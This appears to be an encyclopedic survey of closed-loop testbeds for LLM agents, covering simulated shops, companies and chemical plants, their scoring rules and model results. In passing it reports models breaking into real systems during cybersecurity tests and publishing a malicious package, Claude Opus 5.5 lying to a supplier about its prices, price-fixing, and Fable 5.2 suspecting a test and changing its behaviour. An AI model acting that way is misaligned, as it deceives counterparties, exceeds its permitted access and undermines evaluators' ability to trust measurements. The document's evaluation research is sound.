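# Closed-loop testbeds for LLM agents that act on dynamic systems

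## What a closed-loop testbed is

A closed-loop testbed is a setup for testing how well an AI agent runs a dynamic system, in which the agent's actions affect what it observes next. The agent is a large language model (LLM) joined to software that lets it call tools and act repeatedly. A dynamic system is one whose state changes over time, partly by itself and partly because of what the agent does, such as a shop, a chemical plant, a cloud service or a portfolio of shares. The testbed supplies the environment, the interface through which the agent observes and acts, a schedule of events and the scoring rules. Researchers use such testbeds to find out whether an agent can manage a system over a long run, dealing with the consequences of its earlier decisions, before anyone puts it in charge of a real one.

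### Graded answers and consequences

Most tests of language models pose fixed questions and grade the replies, so the answer to one question doesn't change the next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a survey of environments for LLM agents, calls a setting open-loop when the agent gets one initial observation and commits to a whole sequence of actions. In a closed loop, the agent gets a new observation at every step and can correct course. A test can have many steps without being closed-loop. Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, involves long sequences of clicks, but it compares each predicted click with the one a human annotator made on a saved page, so a wrong click lowers the score without changing which page comes next.

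*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluation as interactive when what the system does changes what it meets next. A short task with one tool call qualifies if the result has that effect, but a scripted dialogue whose later prompts are fixed in advance does not. The paper describes any evaluation as a mapping E: X → Y from admissible evidence X to judgments Y. X is the answer in a one-answer test and the trajectory in an interactive one, where the trajectory is the full record of observations, actions, state changes and costs. The designer of an interactive test has to decide which properties of that record count. The paper also places well-known interactive benchmarks on a grid of evidence against judgment. Most scored only whether the task was completed, few scored recovery from mistakes, and benchmarks that combine tools, memory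 and a changing environment were the rarest. The benchmarks were chosen for influence and adoption, so the grid does not cover the whole field.

They also defend the older format of fixed questions, which need few resources and give comparable, repeatable results. They think a test should be interactive only where interaction is part of the ability being tested. For example, a fixed question can test whether a model knows the formula for a reorder point, but testing whether it will notice that last month's reorder point is out of date probably requires a simulated shop.

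### The formal picture

At each step t, the environment has a system state xₜ (stock on the shelf, pressure in a reactor, cash in the bank). Alongside it runs an exogenous process ξₜ, the part of the world that evolves regardless of the agent, such as weather or interest rates. The agent sees neither directly. It receives an observation oₜ, chooses an action aₜ on the basis of everything it has seen and done so far, and the environment moves on:

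- transition: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)
- reward or cost: rₜ = r(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)
- next observation: oₜ₊₁, which depends on the new state, often with noise

The loop is closed because aₜ affects xₜ₊₁, which in turn affects oₜ₊₁. The split between x and ξ comes from Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022). *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* gives the example of a cloud operator deciding which server should host a virtual machine. The choice affects how much room is left, but not which requests arrive next. If actions don't affect ξ, and f and r are known, a tester can record one series of requests and replay it against any number of agents, even ones that would have acted quite differently from the original operator. This assumption holds only approximately. For example, an agent that trades enough shares to move the price makes part of ξ depend on a.

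The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It supplies prompts, tools and memory, and controls when the model runs. Because a language model reads and writes text, the harness must also turn a pressure reading into text and the model's reply into a valve setting. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a score for "an agent" as a score for the model and harness together. It also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

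Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, shows how much a harness can do. In this experiment on a simulated chemical plant, the software computes the margin to each safety limit and the projected time to reach it, calls the model when an alarm sounds or a periodic check falls due, and tests most proposed actions in a forward simulation before applying them. (How far such choices move scores is a matter for "Whether behaviour in a testbed carries over to deployment".)

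Partial observability means that the agent sees only indirect, noisy or late evidence of the system's true state. Delayed feedback makes this worse because an action's effect may show up long afterward, mixed with the effects of everything since. Alhazmi's forward simulation runs six hours ahead because a change that steadies the reactor now can overfill a vessel later.

A run's horizon is its length, measured in steps or simulated time, and it has to be long enough for such effects to appear. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a power-grid contest in which a run covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps.

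A seed is the number that fixes the random events of a run so that a tester can repeat them. Comparing two agents on the same seed is fairer because both face the same random events, provided the simulator ties each random draw to a date and not to the order of the agent's calls. The model's replies can still differ between runs because the environment's seed does not control them.

Interpreting a score requires two reference runs. The no-action baseline is the result of the same run when nobody intervenes, and the rule-based baseline is the result of a fixed program that uses no language model. Marot and colleagues set the no-action baseline at 0 on their scale. An immediate blackout scores −100, and keeping the grid running for the whole week scores 80, with up to 20 more for cheaper operation. Their expert-system program scored about 25, and the best entry on the track with deliberate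 line disconnections scored 59.26.

The model kept Alhazmi's plant within its limits in all 39 runs, but the plant's ordinary controls did this alone in 24 of them, and a fixed table of rules also did it in the remaining 15. The model was better at diagnosis, naming the true fault in all 15 of those runs, compared with 2 for the rule table.

### A shop that hides its own demand

Suppose a shop receives 10 units of a product each day, keeps no spare stock and earns a $2 margin on each unit. Demand has been 10 units a day, but one morning it rises to 15 and stays there.

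| | Demand (hidden) | Order | Recorded sales | Unsold | Margin earned | Margin missed (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | $20 | $0 |
| After the rise | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | $20 | $10 |
| One larger order | 15 | 20 | 15 | 5 | $30 | $0 |

The first two rows match in every column the agent can see. Sales equal the smaller of demand and stock, so selling out on both days shows only that demand was at least 10 each day. An agent that forecasts from its sales history will order 10 again, sell 10 again and take this as confirmation of its forecast, at a cost of $10 a day.

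Ordering 20 units once would show whether demand has risen, since stock left over at closing time means that every customer was served. Suppose an unsold unit costs $1 to hold. If demand has risen, the shop pays $5 for the five leftover units and gains $10 a day from then on, counting the day of the experiment. If demand has not risen, it pays $10 for ten leftover units and gains nothing. With N days left in the run, the larger order raises expected profit when the probability of a rise exceeds 10/(10N + 5), which is about 3% with 30 days left and 40% with 2. The same probability can therefore justify the experiment early in a run but not at the end, which is one reason a short horizon can make a passive agent look sensible.

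Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem with censored demand. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies a shopkeeper who has only old sales records, in which past stock levels determine how much demand went unrecorded. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) treats the choice in the table as a trade-off between avoiding excess stock and learning how much demand the shop is losing.

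*Learning When to Restart* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where demand also changes over time. Its algorithm compares the distribution of demand across different stretches of time and starts learning afresh when it detects a difference. The paper proves that with S abrupt changes over T periods, the total shortfall against the best decision for each period grows roughly as √(ST), so the average shortfall per day shrinks as the run goes on. The rate is the same whether or not stockouts hide demand. Hidden demand therefore doesn't force a shop to keep losing $10 a day indefinitely, though a language model running the shop has no such guarantee.

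A simulated environment is useful in this example because its designer wrote the demand curve and can therefore fill in the hidden columns, which a real shopkeeper cannot do.

### What can shift

Distribution shift is a change in how an environment behaves, compared with what the agent was built for or has seen so far. It can come from three sources.

The outside conditions, ξ, may start to behave differently while the system itself works as before. The rise in demand is an example. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) simulates a company for 132 months, with the economy turning from favourable to adverse around months 40 to 60. The section "How agents behave when conditions change" covers the losses such changes cause.

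The system's own rules or tools may change, which alters f, r or the form of the observations. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that are renamed but do the same job, tools that keep a familiar name while their documented behaviour changes, and tools that merge, split or swap their order of dependence. In one test, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 multiplies by 0.1, with its interface unchanged. An agent that misses this change carries the wrong number into every later decision, because the result is now part of its history.

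The agent may also cause the change itself. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this idea its standard form for predictive models. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes the data that follow the deployment of a model with parameters θ as D(θ), a function of the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents' actions can also change the environment and create feedback loops. In the shop, customers who keep finding the shelf empty may stop coming.

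It is easy to infer this last kind of change when it hasn't happened. When the shop orders 20, recorded sales rise from 10 to 15 even though demand that day hasn't changed. The order has only changed how much of the demand the agent can observe. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this confusion by recording separately which component changed, when it changed, and what effects appeared in the data. On their account, different data after an ordinary change of policy do not show that the environment shifted. In their own small experiments and in published benchmarks, no single method did best under every changed component. A testbed that varies only demand therefore provides little evidence about the effects of changed tools.

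### Three meanings of risk

Harm in a testbed, such as a tripped reactor or a blacked-out grid, is simulated and recorded in a log, so nobody suffers from it. Testers use these records to predict harm in deployment, and the predictions are only as good as the match between the testbed and the real system. Testers call the mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap.

Running the test can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later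 counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. A live connection makes a test more realistic, and the company wants the field to discuss how to weigh that realism against the danger.

### Before language models

Closed-loop testing is much older than LLM agents. Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, published a model of a chemical process with 12 valves and 41 measurements so that control engineers could try out their methods on it. This model, now known as the Tennessee Eastman process, is the plant that Alhazmi's language models ran 33 years later. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, needed many environments with a common interface. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) provided them, drawing on an earlier collection of Atari games. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*,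 offer a standard interface with tools for reproducibility, and *PC-Gym* (2024) supplies chemical process control problems for reinforcement learning. The French grid operator RTE started its contests to encourage research into running a power network. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the contests needed a simulator, Grid2Op, because programs cannot learn by trial and error on the physical network. Researchers still use Grid2Op. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, writes the grid's next state as a function of state, action and outside disturbance, and forces line outages to see which controllers can keep the grid running. Agents in this tradition mostly trained inside the environment and picked from a predefined set of actions. In the grid contest, they trained on hundreds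 of simulated years of data. Alhazmi's models had a written description of the plant but no training on it.

### Six ways to supply an environment

Builders of testbeds for LLM agents disagree about what to use as the environment. Li and colleagues argue against using the real world because it is expensive, sometimes dangerous, full of private data and impossible to rerun. Hand-built simulators take labour and cover only the situations somebody thought of. Xuan and colleagues think no balance between realism and control is best in every case, and they warn that an agent can score well in a controlled simulator by exploiting its quirks. Six approaches are in use, each with different trade-offs.

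| Environment | Realism it aims for | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules, as in a simulated business | The trade-offs the designer chose to include | Exact, given the seed | Cheap to run; the labour goes into the rules |
| Physical equations, as in a simulated plant | Plausible behaviour even in states nobody has recorded | Exact, given the seed | Cheap to run; needs a sound model of the process |
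| Real software with injected faults | Actual programs, logs and failures | Known fault and a clean restart, though timing varies | Servers and set-up time |
| Recorded data replayed on a clock | Real prices or demand, oddities included | Same history for every agent | Low, but the record cannot react to the agent |
| The live world | The real thing, with no model in between | None, since each day happens once | Real money, real time and possible real harm |
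| Another language model | Free-form responses to actions nobody coded for | Weak, since replies vary with the run and the model version | Little coding, but a model call at each step |

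## Simulated businesses

The most direct way to build a business for an agent to run is to write rules for how many people buy at a given price, how long deliveries take, and what each day costs. An ordinary computer can simulate a year of trading in a few hours, so runs can be very long, and a tester can repeat them from the same seed. Profit serves as a score that needs no grader, and it reflects every decision the agent made or forgot to make. The designer knows the hidden values, so a tester can check whether the agent worked them out.

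### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. Their *Vending-Bench* (2025) gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email and checks its storage and bank balance. For work at the machine, it writes instructions to a sub-agent, a second program that restocks, collects cash and sets prices. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes to 5 hours. The machine costs $2 a day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay this fee for 10 days in a row.

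The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history. To retrieve anything older, it has to use a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a searchable database.

Once a day the program works out what customers bought. For each product, OpenAI's model GPT-4o picks three numbers, which the program then keeps: base sales b, a reference price p₀, and a price elasticity ε, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In symbols the rule comes to roughly this:

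sales = b × (1 − ε(p − p₀)/p₀) × weekday × month × weather × variety

The variety factor rewards a good mix of products and cuts sales by up to half when there are too many. The program then adds noise, rounds the result and caps it at the stock in the machine. If a drink has base sales of 10, a reference price p₀ of $2 and an elasticity ε of 1.5, pricing it at $2.40, or 20% above the reference, cuts sales by 30% to 7. If the drink costs c wholesale, the most profitable price is ½[c + p₀(1 + 1/ε)], or about $2.17 when c is $1. The agent sees none of these numbers, but it could estimate them by trying a few prices and recording sales.

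Few of the early models got that far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. One person with no prior knowledge of the task spent five hours on it and reached $844.

The breakdowns mostly began with a trivial mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. The sub-agent then reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem. Instead, Sonnet in one run declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported a cybercrime to the FBI. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages.

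A full memory doesn't explain the failures well. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across nine models Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the two dates. When they varied the memory of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse. Removing the daily fee didn't help that model either. Without the fee, it tended to wait for the next day over and over.

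### Vending-Bench 2 and its current scores

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but runs for a full simulated year. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs drew many of these problems from its experience with real machines, which "Live markets and real shops" covers. In a conference talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) gave the length of a run as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the same slide.

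OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428, followed by Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. A simulated year cost $104 in model fees with Sol and $810 with Astra, so the agent can be expensive to run even though the environment is cheap. The research organisation Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

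Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable 5.2 came 12th in November.

### CEO-Bench

Running a vending machine involves few decisions, and once an agent has found good suppliers, it can mostly repeat the same actions. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) was designed to simulate a business in which money spent now pays back much later, if at all. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash drops below zero. The simulation lasts 500 days, and the score is the cash left on the last day.

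The agent acts by writing Python programs, which can query 19 database tables, including subscriptions, support tickets and the cash ledger, and call 34 tools that set prices, buy advertising, fund development, add server capacity, commission market research and negotiate with large customers. It can take any number of turns before moving the clock forward a week. At the start of each week, the harness clears the history and leaves only the instructions and a memory file that the agent edits.

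Each day the simulator updates the company's cash:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + revenue from in-app adverts − costs

The company pays every day for server capacity, computing for each unit of use, operations and support, development, advertising, new leads, and research, but subscribers pay only on billing days. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million, so the first month's cash balance was a poor guide to the final result.

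Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Each group has a typical budget and typical standards, and the simulator draws every individual customer's preferences from around those values. The subscription rule compares two quantities. One is the quality the customer perceives, which rises with development and falls with outages, unanswered support requests, tight usage limits and adverts. The other is the quality the customer requires at a given price C:

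required quality = q_min + (q_max − q_min) × ψ(C)

Here q_min and q_max are the customer's lowest and highest standards, and ψ is an S-shaped curve that climbs towards 1 as the price nears the customer's budget. The customer picks the plan with the largest surplus of perceived over required quality, and cancels on a billing day if no affordable plan has one. An example with invented numbers shows how this plays out:

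| | $12 plan | $25 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 55 | 70 |
| Required quality | 50 | 62 |
| Surplus | 5 | 8 |
| Surplus if expectations rise by 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Surplus if expectations rise by 10 | −5 | −2 |

At first the customer takes the $25 plan with a surplus of 8. After a rise of 6, the surplus falls to 2, but the customer still pays $25, so the ledger shows no change. After a rise of 10, the customer leaves. The agent can't see the surplus directly and has to look for signs of it in complaints, support tickets and the cancellations of less patient customers.

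Competitors raise customers' expectations with launches at random intervals. Each launch raises general expectations by either a random jump, which tends to grow over the run, or u × H, whichever is larger. H is the stock of general product improvements that rivals haven't yet copied, and u is a random fraction. If H is 10, u is 0.4 and the random jump is 3, expectations rise by 4 and H falls to 6. The simulation counts improvements aimed at one customer group separately. Rivals copy these more slowly, and the copying raises expectations only in that group. When Chen and colleagues removed the competition, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

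CEO-Bench gives separate parts of its simulator their own streams of random numbers, so one agent's extra calls don't shift the random events that follow. This keeps agents comparable on a shared seed by removing differences that have nothing to do with their choices. For example, repeated market research on a given seed always uncovers the same groups in the same order, whatever else the agent has done. Runs can still differ because the number of new customers depends on the agent's reputation and advertising.

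### How the models ran the company

Chen and colleagues gave each of 16 models three runs, all on seed 42. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run above the starting $1 million, with best results of $12.6 million, $11.3 million and $2.4 million. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs. The best results overstate the typical performance of erratic models. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy at around day 190. Since the seed was the same, the difference between its runs came largely from the model's own decisions. The 16 models do not include the later GPT-6 family or Fable 5.2.

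The three profitable models built very different companies. Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base, centred on one group, until the final week and was still revising its plan near the end. Opus 4.8 explored widely and won more customers early on, but lost them all partway through and became passive once it had a cash reserve. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest and reduced its customer base to zero by day 420. Claude Opus 4.7, which never got back to $1 million, turned early to cutting costs and waiting.

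The better models also made more use of the information they could discover in the simulator. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt within 59 days even in its best run. Opus 4.8 wrote code that sorted subscribers into batches by how long they had stayed and used each batch's renewal rate to forecast the next week's income. Chen and colleagues know which advertising channel works best for each group, so they could also check the models' choices of channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 chose the best channel more often than chance, while three of the weakest models chose it less often than chance.

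No model matched the rule-based baseline, which ended with $15.8 million. This program sets three prices on the first day and never changes them. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for a single customer group, $750 a day advertising to that group from day 20, and $200 a day on general development. It adjusts server capacity to match recent use and halts optional spending when cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research or negotiating.

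The rule-based program that beat Fable 5 had advantages the models lacked. Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions after running each for the full 500 days on the same seed the models faced. It also looks up the best advertising channel in the simulator's table, which the models had to infer from sales. A steady policy can therefore do very well in this market, but a program without that inside knowledge might not have beaten Fable 5. A fairer comparison would tune the rules on some seeds and test them against the models on others. The paper's rough ceiling of $2.2 billion is also uncertain, because it assumes that a company can win nearly every customer and keep them all, then cuts the result by about half to allow for friction.

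### MerchantBench and the agents that stopped working

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, took more of their world from records. The agent runs an online shop for 365 days, choosing from 98,843 products sold on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace in China, with each product's real daily demand from June 2025 to May 2026. It holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop buys the item from the supplier at once and gets its money back only after delivery and settlement, so a burst of orders can drain its cash. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, may list 50 products at a time, and gets a turn every 12 simulated hours. For each listed product, the expected number of orders in an hour is

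λ = D × w × r × ℓ × (p/p₀)^(−ε)

where D is the recorded demand for that day, w the share that falls in that hour, r a multiplier for the shop's star rating and ℓ the prominence of the listing. The last factor is the price effect again, in a form where each 1% price rise cuts orders by about ε%.

Eight models each ran three times in each of two harnesses, for 48 runs in total. The best combination was Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, a harness with built-in planning, memory and code tools. It averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the 217,610 averaged by three people with no experience of online selling. The people earned less on each sale and paid more in fines, but they handled 9,442 orders, compared with Qwen's 1,929. As their cash grew, they moved into more expensive products and followed seasonal demand.

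Many of the agents did less and less over the year. Shi and colleagues measure this by the share of turns with at least one tool call in each agent's least active 30-day stretch. The people scored 100%, and the models ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%. Under the simpler harness, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of its turns in the first quarter and 23% in the last, and a growing share of that activity was checking on supplier problems. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop was beyond saving and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns, although it still could have. In another Qwen run, the agent got the closing date wrong and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left.

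Backlund and Petersson saw the same fading in 2025, when every model's use of tools dropped after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 now keep up a steady pace all year. But a model can stay active and still do poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol under the simpler harness was active in 99.4% of turns even in its worst month and made nearly as many tool calls as the people, yet it finished with 40,890 yuan.

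MerchantBench also has a rule-based baseline that needs no privileged information. It drops products that haven't sold for a week or have supplier trouble, and refills the slots using keywords from the daily market report that every agent can read. It earned 24,480 yuan, and 10 of the 16 model-harness combinations beat it. Whether language models beat fixed rules in a simulated business depends heavily on how much the author of the rules knew.

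### Suppliers who can be talked round

CEO-Bench computes almost every outcome from formulas, and Chen and colleagues defend this choice by pointing at Vending-Bench. There a language model plays the suppliers, and it can reward an agent for promises that no real business would accept. An example from Andon Labs bears them out to some extent. Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and was refused, then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the second supplier matched them. (Such deception, and the price-fixing that Andon Labs has also recorded, belong to "Whether behaviour in a testbed carries over to deployment".)

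Vending-Bench's use of bargaining with suppliers is defensible, because real wholesalers also negotiate in words and usually can't inspect a rival's invoices. In the first version, the suppliers' replies drew on web searches about real firms, and the second version added suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Negotiation also affects only the agent's costs, because a formula determines what customers buy regardless of what the agent writes.

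Formula-driven customers can also behave oddly. In CEO-Bench, the highest price a large customer will accept depends on the product's perceived quality, and its counter-offers approach that price by a fixed rule. For example, with a maximum of $100, a first offer of 60% and a gap that halves each time, the customer offers $60, then $80, then $90. It stops replying if the talks go on too long. Its offers are the same whether the agent argues brilliantly or simply refuses, so an agent can't cheat it with words, but a tester also can't learn whether the agent negotiates well. CEO-Bench does judge the agent's social-media posts, and a score for how each group reacts to them affects the number of new customers within fixed limits.

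Combining the two seems better than using either alone. Code could fix each supplier's lowest price and delivery terms while a language model handles the conversation. Skilful bargaining would then move the price within a range, but empty promises could not push it below the fixed minimum.

### The designer's rules and the winning strategy

A more serious objection to all these testbeds is that their designers chose what the market rewards, so a high score may mean only that an agent's behavior fits the designers' assumptions.

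The scoring rule alone can change which run ranks first. In the first Vending-Bench, Sonnet's best run by net worth kept buying stock while products already in storage went unused. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. It was a different run, and it would have ranked first under the cash-only scoring that version 2 adopted. CEO-Bench also scores only cash, so it gives no credit for paying subscribers that a company still has on day 500. Of the three profitable models, only Fable 5 had any left, and an owner would value its company very differently from the other two.

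Rules inside the market matter as much. In CEO-Bench, rivals are slow to copy improvements made for one customer group, which favours the targeted spending that distinguishes the baseline and the best models from the rest. In MerchantBench, a new listing takes 14 days to reach full prominence and then fades, and 180 days later it gets about 27% of its peak traffic. An agent that found good products and left them alone would slowly lose customers, so part of the penalty for inactivity comes from the formula. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three on the assumption that the remaining products would attract more visitors. This might have worked on a platform that divides a fixed flow of visitors among a shop's products, but the formula for λ has no such effect.

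If these testbeds measured one general talent for business, they should at least rank the models in a similar order, and they do so only in part:

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average (start: $500) | CEO-Bench, best run (start: $1 million) | MerchantBench in Hermes, average (start: 3,000 yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $71,000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million | 52,930 yuan |
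| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,000 | 42,320 yuan |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | $12.6 million | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | – | $365,000 | 59,460 yuan |

GPT-5.6 Sol does well in every column. Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 swap places between the first two columns, and Qwen3.7-Max leads the third after losing most of its money in the second. Differences in harness and small numbers of runs explain some of this variation. In CEO-Bench, moving Fable 5 from the plain harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lowered its result. Still, the column a buyer read would change which agent they chose to run a shop. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year on a Chinese marketplace with 100,000 yuan to start, is designed to make such differences easier to interpret by scoring negotiation, fraud avoidance, solvency, efficiency, execution and learning separately from profit.

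Another difficulty is that later models may have read the published rules. 新智元 reports that during its year on Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This should help, because under a linear rule like the one above, a model can find the best price from sales at just two prices, ignoring noise. But Fable 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its 12th place is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of business skill alone.

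Designers can reduce their own influence by basing more of the simulation on records, as Shi and colleagues did for demand, the frequency of supplier problems and the size of fines. They can also change the rules and check whether the models still rank in the same order. Chen and colleagues partly did this by weakening the competitor, but they tested only one model this way. Their result shows that the rule affects how hard the task is, but not whether it affects which model does best.

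## Simulated industrial plants

The designer of a simulated chemical plant has less freedom than the designer of a simulated shop, who decides how customers react to a price. In the plant, whatever flows into a vessel must flow out, react or accumulate, and energy must balance in the same way. If an agent clears an alarm in one vessel by draining another, the drained vessel runs dry some time later, even if the designer never anticipated that mistake.

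A simulator also lets testers try faults that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant. An agent can't avoid the danger just by stopping the plant whenever something looks wrong. Alhazmi points out that a shutdown means lost production, and that accidents cluster when a plant is stopping or starting up.

The third attraction is that a tester can compare an agent with the controllers that plants already use, since control engineers have spent decades on these problems. In Alhazmi's experiment, for example, a controller with expert-designed additions also kept the plant within its limits in every run, so the language models could not beat it on that measure.

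### The OperAItor plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. About six tonnes of isopropanol an hour enter a heated reactor. Hydrogen leaves through a vent, and the remaining liquid goes to a distillation column with ten trays. Acetone boils at a lower temperature than isopropanol, so its vapour rises to the top, where a condenser turns it back into liquid. The liquid collects in a tank called the reflux drum. Part of it leaves as product, and the rest (the reflux) runs back down the column to keep the product pure. In normal operation the plant makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour.

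The model has 113 variables, 41 of which are quantities that build up or run down over time, such as the liquid and energy on each tray. The other 72, which include temperatures and flows, are determined by those 41 at every instant. The simulator solves for all of them every six seconds of plant time.

Eight controllers adjust the valves once a minute to hold levels, temperatures and pressures at their targets, and 22 alarms warn of trouble. Eleven protective functions, called interlocks, override the controllers when a quantity passes a danger limit, and six of them shut the plant down. They read the simulator's true state, so a faulty sensor can affect the controllers but not the interlocks.

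The agent supervises the controllers, and the interlocks can override it. It can change a controller's target within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can't move a valve directly, retune a controller or switch off an interlock. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting the agent's role in this way, with an outside check on every proposal before it reaches the plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) tested a similar design on a batch mixer and a single reactor. In OperAItor, by contrast, the reactor feeds a column, so correcting a problem in one can disturb the other.

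### A leak in the reflux drum

The balance equation for the reflux drum is short:

change in liquid = liquid condensed − reflux − product withdrawn − leak

Normally 80 kilomoles an hour flow from the drum back to the column as reflux and 73.2 leave as product, so the condenser must supply 153.2 to keep the drum's level steady. (A kilomole is a fixed number of molecules; for acetone it weighs 58 kg.) One of the test faults is a leak of 100 kilomoles an hour. The level controller responds by withdrawing less product, but even with no product flow, the drum loses 26.8 kilomoles an hour more than it receives if the other flows stay the same. Somebody has to reduce the reflux or condense more vapour to keep the drum from emptying.

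The leak starts at minute 10. A statistical monitor compares 42 readings and controller outputs with normal operation and calls the agent when the pattern looks abnormal in three consecutive half-minute samples. The software then ranks likely faults, looks up the related equipment and permitted actions, and prompts the language model for up to three commands.

With no agent, the drum reaches its low limit at about minute 46 and an interlock stops the plant. Without checks on its proposals, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level. The controller then let more liquid out, and the plant stopped at about minute 23. Testing proposals on a copy of the plant first led to a lower feed rate and a higher target temperature at the top of the column. The temperature controller cools the column top with reflux, so a higher target leaves more liquid in the drum. These changes kept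 the plant running until the leak's scheduled end.

More information didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In a side experiment on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz added operating manuals and process descriptions to the prompt. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed increasing reflux while the drum was draining.

### Five ways to check an action

The main experiment varied how the software checked a proposal before sending it to the plant:

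- No check, except that the plant's interface must accept the command.
- A judge, which is a second call to the same language model. It reads the proposal and the evidence, then approves or rejects.
- A digital twin, a copy of the plant that runs each proposal 30 minutes ahead and compares the result with doing nothing.
- Fixed rules about whether the cited evidence exists, whether the proposal names the relevant hazard, and whether the agent has the authority and has followed procedure.
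- The same rules plus a 30-minute projection. This rejects an action that would cross a danger limit, or that would leave a safety margin smaller than doing nothing would by more than a fifth of its normal size.

An agent gets up to four attempts per decision. If all four fail, the judge and the rules send nothing, but the twin can still send the best partial remedy if that is better than doing nothing.

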